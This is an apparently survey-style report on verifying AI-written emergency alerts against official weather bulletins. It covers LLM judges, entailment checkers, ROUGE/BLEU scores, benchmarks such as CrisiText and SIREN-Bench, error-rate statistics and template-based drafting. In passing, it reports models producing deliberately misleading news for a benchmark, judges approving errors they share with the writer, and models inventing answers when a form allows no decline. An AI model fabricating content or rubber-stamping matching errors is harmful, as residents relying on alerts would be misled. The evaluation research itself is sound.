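A checker that doesn't have the bulletin can miss distortions in an alert. In *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), seven language models wrote 5,880 misleading news articles, some from a topic alone and others by rewriting a real article. The rewrites looked more credible because they kept the real article's institutions and attributions. A fact-checking program then searched the web for support for the articles' claims. For one of the seven methods of getting models to write these articles, the program found support for 79% of the claims in the rewrites, compared with 12% in the articles written from a topic alone. It had found support for 96% of the claims in the original articles. Huang and colleagues conclude that detecting distortions this subtle requires comparing an article directly with its source.

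The models in *VEX-Bench* misled readers deliberately, but an accidental error in an alert is hidden in the same way. The agency, county and storm are all real, so a web search would confirm most of the alert.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much the source helps language-model judges, which are models instructed to find errors in another model's text. In one case, an assistant had passages giving the price per square foot of adding a second floor to a house, but answered that the passages didn't allow it to determine the cost. The judge found nothing wrong in three attempts without the passages, but flagged the answer when it had them. A judge without the bulletin could likewise miss an error in an alert that says "officials have not given an end time", because the statement sounds careful and is false only if the bulletin gives one.

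Using a stronger judge didn't make up for a missing source. Three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more had a balanced accuracy of 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it passes, so guessing scores 50%.

The judge also needs the correct source and little else. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge the source for a different answer, its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, compared with 7.5 when it had the correct source. Adding a good human-written summary to a news article also raised the share of correct sentences the judge flagged, from 31% to 70%, because it began to flag correct sentences that the summary didn't mention. Showing the judge a colleague's alert as an example of a good alert could cause the same problem.

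Some detectors classify text as false by its style alone. Aristombayeva and colleagues had a model rewrite true Russian news articles without changing any facts. One detector flagged 35% of the original articles as false and 100% of the rewritten ones. It would probably also flag every alert written by a language model, which would make it useless for checking them.

### Keyword rules, entailment models and judges

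Keyword rules are fast and easy to inspect, but they find only the phrases that someone thought to include. Fadurudeen's rule found 4 of 57 false reassurances, and 17 of its 21 flags were wrong. It also made an ineffective fix look successful. The rule counted false reassurance in 21.7% of the blind model's answers without the fix, and in 5.8% when the model had to disclose that it couldn't see live alerts.

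Rules that compare numbers can also make mistakes. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, describe a checker that their company sells. It combines the answers of several models and applies a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. The rule decided 136 claims, correctly rejecting 29 and wrongly rejecting 107. Such a rule should do better on alerts, where the software can compare numbers of the same kind, such as gust speeds or end times, but nobody has measured this.

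An entailment model is usually a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Given a bulletin and a claim, it returns the probability that the bulletin supports the claim. It takes little compute to run, but it can be wrong with high confidence. The one Kumar and colleagues tested gave claims with a known error a median support score of 0.986, barely below the 0.995 it gave error-free claims.

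Results were much better when the same model compared each claim with each piece of evidence and the comparisons were arranged in a graph. This method found 92.7% of the errors in answers that stayed close to their source, about the same as a language-model judge (91.5%), and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries that paraphrased their source, it flagged 96% of the bad summaries but also 92% of the good ones. The method would suit alerts that repeat a bulletin's wording, but it might not suit plain-language rewrites.

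The most useful comparison comes from LLM-AggreFact, a public collection of 29,320 test claims from 11 datasets. Each claim has a source document and a human label.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language-model judges without the source | 56.5–58.7% |
| Entailment graph | 62.1% |
| MiniCheck, a small model trained to check facts | 75.0% |
| Language-model judges with the source | 77.5–79.5% |
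| Nimble, the best single model on the public leaderboard | 79.5% |
| GauntletScore | 79.5% |

The judges' scores come from a sample of 1,100 claims, so small differences between them mean little. GauntletScore's margin of error is about one percentage point. It passes 82% of supported claims and flags 77% of unsupported ones, so the best checkers in late 2026 still miss nearly a quarter of the unsupported claims in this test.

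Bulletins may be easier to check against than the average document in the collection. GauntletScore did best on sources under 200 words, and it detected 91% of the unsupported claims in the portion from Niu and colleagues, whose tasks include turning data records into prose. In summaries of news articles, it detected only 33 of 57 (58%).

More reasoning doesn't seem to help much. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tested the language model Astra on 495 claims from the same collection, and Astra averaged 74% at both low and high reasoning effort. Jev, a model that chooses from fixed answers instead of writing text, averaged 73%.

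Judges look more reliable on some other tests. In *DocScope* (2026), GPT-5.4 matched human labels for factual consistency 90.8% of the time. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared several judges with one human annotator, sentence by sentence. The best judge disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, while a small Llama model disagreed on up to 29%. An office that runs a small model on its own computers can therefore expect more errors.

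### What judges miss

Language models sometimes miss changed numbers when they check a claim against evidence. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) took true claims with supporting evidence and changed the numbers in the claims to make them false. When the new number was written as a word, such as "fifteen" in place of "12", GPT-5 still called 14% of the claims true, GPT-4o 27% and GPT-4o mini 43%. These models are now old and the evidence was often long, so current models would probably do better with a ten-line bulletin.

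They did far worse when number signs replaced the digits. GPT-5 rejected only 20% of those claims. A judge could therefore pass an alert with an unfilled template field, such as "gusts of ## mph", although a one-line rule would catch it.

Judges can also reject acceptable rounding. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 83% of the original true claims, but only 61% after Aarnes and Setty rounded the numbers and 44% after they replaced them with correct ranges. Code that applies the agency's rounding rules avoids both kinds of error.

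Implied claims are harder to check than stated ones. "Get to your storm cellar" contains no false statement, so a judge may treat it as ordinary advice even though it suggests a tornado. According to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the company that makes Jev warns that Jev may read the scope of a statement and words like "not" too literally. Language-model judges told to watch for both problems still repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, though that study tested grading against written criteria, not against a source. One possible remedy, which no study has tested on alerts, is to ask a model what a resident would believe after reading the alert, then check each belief against the bulletin.

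Omissions are even harder for a judge to detect, because there is no wrong text to find. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made flawed versions of clinical notes, each with one error, and tested whether judges scored them below the correct versions. The judges did so 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where chance would give 50%. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that omissions are harder to detect when less is missing, so an alert that lacks only its end time is likely to be a hard case.

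Fox and colleagues improved detection by listing the facts in the source and checking the note for each one. Their most sensitive method caught 37% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of complete ones. Omissions are easier to detect in alerts, because an office can list about seven essential facts in advance and code can check most of them.

Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, changes the source instead. If an alert includes the end time, changing that time from 6:45 to 7:45 in the bulletin should make the alert's text less probable to a language model. If the alert omits the end time, the probability should hardly change. In tests on meeting summaries, this method distinguished a summary that contained a fact from one that omitted it 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 64% for the best method that used only the text.

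The judge may also make the same mistakes as the writer. If a model writes "7:45 PM" because it misread a time zone, a second copy of that model may misread it the same way and approve the alert. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate weaker models because they mark wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, cites a finding that, on one set of multiple-choice tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

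A judge from another company helps somewhat. Song planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. Code that compares the times avoids a model's misreadings if it takes the bulletin's times from the CAP fields.

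### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose 2% of drafts are faulty, and a checker flags 95% of faulty drafts (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of sound ones (its specificity). Of 1,000 drafts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Sound | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 flags are right, or 28%. In general, if $p$ is the share of faulty drafts,

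$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

The checker is still very useful. One draft in 50 is faulty before the check, but only one in 932 is faulty among those that pass. Most flags are false alarms because sound drafts are much more common than faulty ones.

Raising the sensitivity to 99% would barely change the share of flags that are right, bringing it to only 29%. Raising the specificity to 99% would bring it to 66%. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that 2% of drafts are faulty. If 10% were faulty, the original checker's flags would be right 68% of the time.

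Current judges would do worse than the one in this example. If a checker did as well on whole alerts as GauntletScore does on single claims, only 8% of its flags would be right.

Checking each claim separately also increases false alarms. Suppose an alert has seven claims, and the checker wrongly flags each sound claim 5% of the time, independently of the others. It would flag about 30% of sound alerts, since $1 - 0.95^7 \approx 0.30$. To pass 95% of sound alerts, it would have to pass 99.3% of sound claims. A vendor's "95% specificity" could therefore mean one false alarm in every 20 sound alerts or nearly one in three, depending on whether it refers to alerts or claims.

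An operator handling 30 drafts during a bad storm would get about two flags from the checker in the table, and probably at most one would be a real error. Two flags are manageable. The greater risk is that the operator learns that flags are usually wrong and starts to dismiss them without reading. Hobbs and Hinson say this is why their checker counts evidence against a claim only when two models agree, even though it then catches fewer errors than their strictest model alone.

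False alarms also delay the alert. The Carr County storm moves half a mile every minute, so if someone spends five minutes on a false alarm, the storm travels two and a half miles with no alert. Most of the delay probably comes from a person reading the flag and deciding what to do, rather than from the software. The omission check in *OmitEHR* (Lin, 2026), built for summaries of medical records, took less than 20 seconds per summary, and an alert is much shorter.

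The wording of the flag therefore affects how quickly the operator can check it. An operator can resolve "Alert: 80 mph. Bulletin: 60 mph" in a few seconds, but has to reread both texts if the flag only says "possible unsupported content". Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of the source and required the judge to cite one for each complaint. False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, with almost no loss in the errors found. The operator can also use the citation to find the relevant sentence in the bulletin.

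Only comparisons that code makes reliably, such as those of times, areas and wind speeds, should block an alert. A judge's doubts about a sentence should produce a flag, which the operator can often clear without deciding whether the judge is right. If the judge flags "winds have downed power lines in Milton" and the operator can't find the claim in the bulletin within a few seconds, the operator can delete it without removing anything residents need, even if the lines are down.

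## Measuring how often a system errs

Suppose an office has checked 66 of a system's alerts and found no errors. The system may be excellent, or it may get one alert in 20 wrong and have made no errors in this sample by chance. To find out, the office has to run the system on many more bulletins, have people check the alerts for errors, and calculate how much of the result could be due to chance.

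The office also has to decide whether to count wrong claims or alerts that contain an error. If 1% of claims are wrong and the errors are independent, about 7% of alerts with seven claims contain at least one error. The share of alerts with an error is more useful to the office, because residents receive the whole alert.

No published dataset appears to combine official bulletins, the alerts models wrote from them, and labels for every factual error. The closest datasets measure how well a warning matches another text, how well it reads, or how many key points it covers. They draw on forecast text, questions about severe weather, and warnings based on lists of events.

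### CrisiText

Gonella and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write the more than 100,000 warnings in *CrisiText*, which cover 17,771 crises of 13 types. They took the natural disasters from FEMA's archive of IPAWS alerts and the attacks from the Global Terrorism Database.

The expert review of 1,000 warnings found wrong suggestions in five, or 0.5%. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 1.2%. The figure covers bad advice rather than factual errors, and Gonella and colleagues acknowledge that they analyzed factual accuracy only to a limited extent.

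They also tested whether a language model could replace human judges. Crowdworkers and a Llama model each read pairs of warnings and chose the one with the better tone or the better instructions. They made the same choice 83.3% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa takes into account:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.65, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 52% agreement.

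That score is respectable, but the task was easy because each pair contained one good warning and one that GPT-4o-mini had deliberately made worse. One of the bad warnings, about ground saturated by weeks of rain, suggested using towels to soak up the water around the house. A judge that can reject such advice may still miss a less obvious error, such as a wrong end time.

### Why a model-written reference can't settle fidelity

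*CrisiText* also uses its good warnings as reference messages, which it treats as correct when scoring other models. GPT-4o-mini turned each official alert into a list of events and then wrote the warnings, so it could have changed information at either step.

In the paper's own example, the reference message differs slightly from the official alert. The alert described ground in western Washington that "remains saturated from heavy rainfall over the past several weeks", while the reference message gives the cause as "continuous heavy rainfall". Heavy rain over several weeks need not be continuous, so a strict coder would mark that word as unsupported. A model that wrote "weeks of heavy rain" would be more faithful to the alert but would match the reference less well than one that wrote "continuous".

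If the reference message had contained a more serious error, such as 70 mph instead of 60, every model that kept the correct speed would likewise lose points. A high score shows that a model writes like GPT-4o-mini, not necessarily that it follows the bulletin.

A reference message is more useful if a person has checked each of its claims against the bulletin. Even then, it is only one of many faithful ways to write the alert.

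### Why overlap scores miss a wrong wind speed

Researchers often compare a model's text with a reference using ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the two texts share, and ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with gaps. BLEU combines the shares of matching sequences of one, two, three and four words:

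$$\text{BLEU} = B \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

$B$ is a penalty for text shorter than the reference, and equals 1 otherwise.

Take the faithful Carr County alert as the reference:

> Severe thunderstorm warning for northern Carr County until 6:45 PM. Storm near Milton moving east at 30 mph with 60 mph gusts and quarter-size hail. Expect damage to roofs, siding and trees. Go indoors now.

One model copies this exactly but changes "60 mph" to "80 mph". Another keeps every fact and rewords the alert:

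> A severe thunderstorm warning covers northern Carr County until 6:45 PM. Expect 60 mph gusts, quarter-size hail, and damage to roofs, siding and trees. The storm is near Milton, heading east at 30 mph. Go inside now.

| Score (1 is a perfect match) | Wrong wind speed | Faithful rewording |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| BLEU | 0.92 | 0.42 |

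These figures ignore punctuation and capital letters and treat "6:45" and "quarter-size" as single words. Other settings would change them slightly. The reference has 35 words and the first model got 34 of them right, so its ROUGE-1 score is 34/35. The wrong word moves the storm from the lowest damage category to the highest, but ROUGE gives it the same weight as "the" or "near".

BERTScore is designed to recognize rewording. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, and the score matches each word with the most similar word in the other text. This lets "inside" match "indoors". But "60" and "80" also appear in very similar contexts, so their lists tend to be similar too. If their similarity were 0.9 and every other word matched perfectly, the alert with the wrong speed would score 0.997.

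The *CrisiText* results show the same weakness on real data. Warnings with deliberately wrong instructions scored 0.359 on ROUGE-1 and 0.141 on BLEU when compared with the reference warnings. Warnings from the best untrained Llama setup, which had official guidance or examples to follow, scored lower, at 0.305 and 0.083. This is probably because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the deliberately wrong warnings and the references, so they share a style.

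### CrisiLangs

For *CrisiLangs* (October 2026), Gonella and colleagues had native speakers translate the 1,000 expert-reviewed warnings, from 411 crises, into four other languages. They trained a Llama model on all five languages. For each event, annotators compared three versions generated at temperatures of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. They chose the 0.2 version most often in every language, and it received 278 of the 485 choices overall (57%).

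Having an annotator choose among three warnings can't give an error rate. If all three have the same wrong time, the annotator still picks one unless they reject the whole set. The event descriptions were also machine translations, so a warning could match a description that was itself wrong.

The rejections are more informative. The automatic scores barely reflect the 13 events for which the Bulgarian annotator turned down all three warnings:

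| Bulgarian warnings, temperature 0.2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU | BERTScore | Events with all three versions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without guidelines | 0.281 | 0.138 | 0.912 | 0 of 50 |
| With guidelines | 0.283 | 0.128 | 0.911 | 13 of 50 |

Average BERTScores all fell between 0.865 and 0.925 across the languages, temperatures and models in the study, including an untrained model, so the metric showed little difference between them. Because the scale ends at 1, an office that saw a score of 0.911 for its Bulgarian warnings could easily think they were nearly perfect.

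Only one person judged the Bulgarian warnings, so another speaker might have rejected more or fewer. Even if that person's judgment were perfect, 13 rejections out of 50 would be compatible with a true rejection rate from 16% to 40%.

The standard ROUGE software also discards Cyrillic and Greek letters, which would have left about 2% of the Bulgarian words and 5% of the Greek ones. The team replaced that part of the program. An office that used the default settings would get a score for Bulgarian based on almost none of the text.

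### The Zephyrus-R1 rubric

A rubric, or list of criteria with a description for each score, can measure more than word overlap. Yu and colleagues had language models score forecast discussions from 1 to 10 on six criteria by comparing each with a discussion that a Weather Service forecaster wrote for the same date.

| Criterion | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | Keeps the main weather features and hazards and adds none |
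| Place and time | Gives clear areas and periods without inventing the timing |
| Hazards | Puts the main hazards first and keeps distinctions such as "possible" and "expected" |
| Reasoning | Explains the weather with correct causes |
| Temperature and precipitation type | Avoids implausible cold, snow or ice |
| Calibrated detail | Invents no times, numbers or patterns and matches the forecaster's confidence |

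This covers invented details and unsupported escalation better than any overlap score, but it doesn't separate them. A low score for calibrated detail could mean a made-up time or an overconfident tone. Averaging hides the problem further. A report with a 1 for fidelity, a 1 for calibrated detail and a 10 for everything else would average 7, or 0.67 on the final 0-to-1 scale.

It is also unknown how well the rubric detects swapped details, such as one wind speed replaced by another, because the team built it without examples of that error. GPT-5.2 made faithful paraphrases of some human reports and damaged others by removing claims, adding claims from unrelated reports, or both. It then refined the criteria until they separated the two groups.

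The team tested each system on 197 dates from 2019 and 2020. Three language models acted as judges and gave each report a rubric score and a claim score, which combines precision and recall.

| System | Rubric: GPT-OSS | Rubric: Gemma | Rubric: Mistral | Claims: GPT-OSS | Claims: Gemma | Claims: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B, trained with the rubric and claim score | 0.260 | 0.778 | 0.728 | 0.312 | 0.736 | 0.615 |
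| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.170 | 0.713 | 0.698 | 0.297 | 0.801 | 0.660 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.168 | 0.736 | 0.721 | 0.286 | 0.732 | 0.570 |

The trained Qwen model has the highest average score, 0.571 against 0.556 for GPT-5.6-Luna. But two of the three judges gave GPT-5.6-Luna the best claim score, which reflects factual fidelity more closely than a report's overall quality does. GPT-OSS, one of the three judges, was also the judge during Qwen's training, which may partly explain why Qwen's lead is largest on GPT-OSS's rubric.

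The scores depend much more on which model judges the claims than on which system wrote them. Across 15 systems, GPT-OSS found support for 15% of the claims in the reports, Mistral for 28% and Gemma for 58%. A vendor could therefore nearly quadruple its reported share of supported claims by switching from GPT-OSS to Gemma as the judge.

Human experts can't easily settle how often a system errs, because they often disagree. When the three meteorologists labeled the same claims, kappa for each pair was only 0.21 to 0.31. Agreement on alerts should be higher, because claims about large weather systems leave more room for interpretation than an end time does.

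The human discussion is also a poor substitute for a bulletin because the forecaster had to predict the weather, while the models had data showing what followed. If a forecaster expected rain and the day was dry, a model that correctly reported dry weather would seem to contradict the reference.

### SIREN-Bench

*SIREN* (Ni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more of the warning process. Its benchmark, SIREN-Bench, has 600 questions about US weather events in 2021, from floods and tornadoes to fog and drought. The questions cover 19 tasks, such as identifying the hazard, predicting how long it will last, estimating the damage, and deciding what to tell the public. In 24 of the questions, a system has to do several of these tasks for the same event.

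The best system averaged only 0.443 out of 1 on the separate tasks. It used Qwen3.7-Plus and could train small prediction models on cases from earlier years. The best score on the multi-step questions was 0.379.

These scores are weak evidence of fidelity, because most of the tasks require a prediction or a decision and none involves restating a bulletin. The closest task is the public warning task, in which the tested model states what instruction the public should receive. A language model picks out the essential points of the official instruction, and the score is the share of those points that appear in the answer.

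This measures recall, so additions don't lower the score. If the essential points were "go indoors" and "stay away from windows", an answer with both would score 100% even if it also included an evacuation order for Milton and a closure notice for Highway 9. A long answer that mentions every common safety tip is more likely to score high than a short, accurate one.

The human check of this scoring was fairly encouraging. Annotators accepted the evaluator's judgment 74% of the time and ranked the answers similarly. But they used the same guidelines as the evaluator, which don't penalize invented details.

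The scoring of numbers would also be too generous for alerts. For durations, injuries and costs, Ni and colleagues use

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + |\hat{y} - y| / |y|}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer and $y$ is the true value. By this formula, a forecast of 80 mph for a 60 mph gust would score 0.75. An answer of zero always scores 0.5, while an answer three times too high scores 0.33, so a model that is unsure does better by guessing low. This may be reasonable for estimating crop damage, but an alert should either have the bulletin's number or fail.

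### Scoring each kind of error separately

No benchmark for emergency alerts appears to score invented details, conflicts with the source and unsupported escalation separately. Some work on other kinds of text separates the first two.

*LEMON* (2026), a study of how to use a model's internal signals to detect bad outputs, used a language-model judge to mark errors in summaries and in descriptions written from data. In one summary, the judge marked three invented claims, including that an airport worker was exhausted. In another, it marked "15-time Grammy winner" as conflicting with the article because the article gave B.B. King 30 nominations. It also marked a correct explanation of DNA replication as unsupported because the source didn't contain it. For the same reason, a study of alerts would have to exempt approved safety advice.

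*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses one prompt for contradictions and another for fabrications. An unsupported claim doesn't count as a contradiction, and a wrong date or number doesn't count as a fabrication if it merely contradicts a known fact. These rules help avoid double counting, but the prompts compare text with facts about the world. To use them on alerts, a researcher would have to replace "real-world information" with "the bulletin" and retest the prompts.

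Other disaster benchmarks measure different skills. *DisastQA* (2026) tests whether models answer questions about disasters correctly and completely, and *How LLMs React to Industrial Spatio-Temporal Data?* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses traffic incidents to test for hallucination in more than one language. None of these schemes measures escalation, so a study of alerts would have to score it separately on the CAP scales.

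### Choosing the test cases

A sound study would start with real alerts. FEMA's archive has alerts from more than 1,450 organizations, going back to 2012. Recent alerts are better for testing, because a model may have seen older ones in training. The Weather Service's live feed is less convenient, because researchers have to record each alert while it is active.

The sample should include every hazard the office handles. Fadurudeen deliberately sampled across hazards, but of the 69 alert cases, 21 were about coastal hazards, 11 about air quality and only five about severe thunderstorms, and those five came from three separate events. The study therefore provides very little evidence about thunderstorm warnings, however good its average result.

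It should also include the cases most likely to cause trouble:

| Case | Error it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Updates and cancellations | An alert that repeats old information |
| Test messages | A test presented as a real emergency |
| Bulletins with no end time | An invented end time |
| Record-breaking values | A "corrected" number |
| Days with no bulletin | An alert about nothing |

On days without emergencies, the software should run exactly as it would during a storm, but with an empty feed, and the correct result is no alert. A study that leaves out these days would miss any system that invents warnings when the feed is empty.

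Difficult cases will be more common in such a sample than in real life, so the results need reweighting. Suppose tornado alerts make up 5% of an office's alerts but half of the test, and the system errs on 4% of them and on 1% of everything else. The raw error rate would be 2.5%. The rate the office should expect is

$$0.05 \times 4\% + 0.95 \times 1\% = 1.15\%$$

### Labeling the results

At least two people should label each alert independently, without knowing which system wrote it. Including some human-written alerts would make the labeling fairer and show whether the model is better or worse than the office's current practice. The people who built the system shouldn't label its output.

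The labeling rules have to be final before anyone sees the results. Fadurudeen wrote categories after a first pass had flagged 25 answers, and applying them removed 22 of those flags and added four new ones. The categories may well be better, but a reader can't rule out that the results influenced them.

Researchers should report kappa as well as percentage agreement, because percentage agreement looks high whenever errors are rare. Suppose two raters each find errors in 20 of 1,000 alerts, but only 10 alerts are flagged by both. They agree on 980 alerts, or 98%, even though each missed half of the alerts the other flagged. Chance alone would produce 96.1% agreement, so kappa is only 0.49.

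Evaluators can also plant known errors, such as a changed end time, in some of the alerts. If the raters catch only 80% of the planted errors, they have probably missed some of the real ones too. An observed error rate of 2% would suggest a true rate of about 2.5%, provided the real errors are no harder to find than the planted ones.

Language models that check claims automatically are not accurate enough to do all the labeling when the error rate being measured is low. The best ones pass about 82% of supported claims and flag about 77% of unsupported ones. Such a checker would flag 18% of the claims from a perfect system and 19.2% from a system that gets 2% of its claims wrong. A small change in the checker's accuracy could easily hide this 1.2-point difference.

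Measuring the error rate takes more human time than money. Fadurudeen's 585 model calls cost $4.73 in total. If two people each spend five minutes on each of 300 alerts, the labeling takes 50 hours of work.

### How many alerts are enough

When a test finds no errors in $n$ alerts, a standard upper limit for the true error rate is

$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2}, \quad z = 1.96$$

None of the 66 answers from the production version of Fadurudeen's assistant was false reassurance, so the top of the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its rate of false reassurance is 3.84/69.84, or 5.5%. A system with a true rate of 5.5% would get through 66 cases without an error about once in 42 tries. That is unlikely, but an office that sends hundreds of alerts a year shouldn't assume its system makes no errors.

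To find out how large a test has to be, start with the chance of seeing at least one error in $n$ alerts when the true rate is $p$:

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Setting this to 95% and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| True error rate | Alerts needed for a 95% chance of seeing an error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

About 300 alerts are enough to detect an error that occurs 1% of the time, but not to measure its rate well. If a test finds three errors in 300 alerts, the estimate is 1% and the 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 2.9%. The office could then expect anywhere from 3 to 29 errors in its next 1,000 alerts.

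The 300 alerts also all have to address the same question. If they are split evenly among ten hazards, each hazard gets 30, and finding no errors in 30 alerts is still consistent with an error rate of up to 11.4%. An office that wants to rule out a 1% error rate for tornado warnings needs to check about 300 tornado warnings.

Comparing two systems takes even more. To have an 80% chance of telling an error rate of $p_1$ from one of $p_2$, a test with separate samples needs roughly

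$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

alerts from each system. For rates of 2% and 1%, this is about 2,300. Running both systems on the same bulletins can reduce the number, because differences in difficulty between bulletins then affect both systems equally.

These calculations assume that the alerts are independent. Three updates about the same storm share most of their text, so a model that misreads the first will probably misread the others. Fadurudeen's version with alerts and neutral instructions had no false reassurance in 69 cases, which gives an upper limit of 5.3% on the rate. But the cases came from 59 separate events, and using 59 as the sample size raises the limit to 6.1%. The simplest solution is to sample one bulletin per event, unless the test is about updates.

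### Weighting errors by consequence

In a simple error count, a wrong hail size weighs the same as a false cancellation of a tsunami warning, which could send people back to the beach before the wave arrives. *Beyond Truth Discovery* (2026) grades false claims about disasters by the harm they could cause if people believed them. Its examples of serious harm include unsafe decisions about evacuation or shelter, delayed medical care, and rejection of official guidance. The study covers social media posts, but errors in alerts could be graded the same way.

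An office could give minor errors a weight of 1 and errors that could put someone in danger a weight of 25. In this constructed example, the system with more errors comes out ahead:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts tested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Minor errors (weight 1) | 30 | 4 |
| Dangerous errors (weight 25) | 0 | 4 |
| All errors | 30 | 8 |
| Weighted total | 30 | 104 |

The weight of 25 is a judgment. Emergency managers should choose the weights before they see the results, and the study should publish the unweighted counts so that others can try different weights. System A has the lower total as long as a dangerous error counts at least seven times as much as a minor one. Few emergency managers would choose a lower weight, so the exact weight matters little to the choice between these two systems. System B's count of four dangerous errors matters much more, because another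 1,000 alerts could easily produce one or eight.

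## Preventing errors before an alert is sent

An office can prevent some errors by limiting what the model writes. For example, if code copies the end time straight from the bulletin, the model can't change it. But each restriction also reduces the benefit of using a model, which can describe unusual events that no template covers.

No published study appears to have compared the errors different drafting methods make on the same bulletins, so the comparison here is based on how each method works. The template experiments used human-written messages, and the evidence on trust in AI-written messages comes from ads and surveys.

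### Four ways to produce an alert

A fixed template is finished text with blanks, which code fills from the bulletin:

> Severe thunderstorm warning for [area] until [time]. [Speed] gusts and [size] hail. Go indoors now.

An office with hundreds of templates could have a model read the bulletin and return only the number of the template to use. Another method lets the model write its own sentences, with a marker such as GUST or END wherever a value belongs. Code then replaces each marker with a value such as "60 mph" or "6:45 PM", so the model cannot change the values. In free rewriting, the model writes everything, including the values.

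| Method | Errors it rules out | Errors that remain | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Invented details, changed values | An outdated bulletin, the wrong template, standard text that doesn't fit the event | Facts that have no blank, hazards that have no template |
| Template chosen by a model | Invented sentences, changed values | All of the above, with the model now making the choice | The same as a fixed template |
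| Free wording, locked values | Changed numbers, times and areas | Invented incidents, overstated certainty, omissions, values in the wrong role | Facts that have no field, some awkward sentences |
| Free rewriting | None | All | Somebody has to check every word |

When a model picks the template, a single mistake can change the whole message. It might choose "leave now" for a bulletin that tells people to prepare to leave. Code can narrow the choice by offering only templates that match the bulletin's hazard and CAP levels. The list also needs a "none of these" option, because models tend to make up an answer when a form doesn't let them decline.

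To enforce locked values, code should reject any draft that has a digit or place name outside the markers, or that lacks a required marker. These checks would still pass "GUST winds have downed power lines in AREA", which invents damage, and "Stay indoors from END", which uses the end time as a start time. Locking the values protects facts that code could have checked anyway, and a person or a second model still has to find the invented damage.

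The wind speed is the hardest value to lock because CAP has no standard field for it. If the code can't find a gust speed where the issuing agency normally puts it, it should stop and prompt a person for the value rather than let the model supply it.

### The Warning Lexicon and the Message Design Dashboard

Offices in the United States already have a large free library of template text that doesn't depend on a language model. *The Warning Lexicon* (2023) describes how Sutton, Olson and Waugh built it. They took apart 470 message templates from eight metropolitan areas and reduced 372 protective actions to 112. Few of the templates described a hazard's effects, so the team wrote 93 impact statements, mostly from the websites of federal agencies and the American Red Cross. Fifteen hazard experts reviewed the content for accuracy, and communication experts then reviewed the wording. They dropped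 "stay away from sick people", for example, because it could stigmatize some groups and because people often can't tell who is sick.

The result covers 48 hazards, with separate text for before and during an event. A typical impact statement begins "BLIZZARD conditions in [location] [may/will] bring blowing snow and high winds". The writer fills in the location and chooses "may" or "will".

An alert written from a template can still exaggerate if the template leaves a choice between "may" and "will". Using "will" for a blizzard that is only possible is an unsupported escalation, and no software flags it. An office could have code choose the verb from the CAP certainty field, with "may" for Possible and "will" for Observed. Likely would need its own wording, such as "is likely to".

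Standard text can also be too strong for a particular storm. Hurricanes and tropical storms share one impact statement, which mentions "injury or death, loss of power and water". If a bulletin forecasts minor flooding from a weak tropical storm, an alert that says the storm "will cause" everything on that list would go well beyond the bulletin. An office should decide which warning levels a statement suits before approving it.

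The lexicon is only in English. Some of the hazard experts declined to confirm statements for hazards such as blizzards, ice storms and poor air quality, partly because they worried that local offices would send too many alerts or repeat ones the Weather Service had already sent. The team checked those statements against existing guidance instead.

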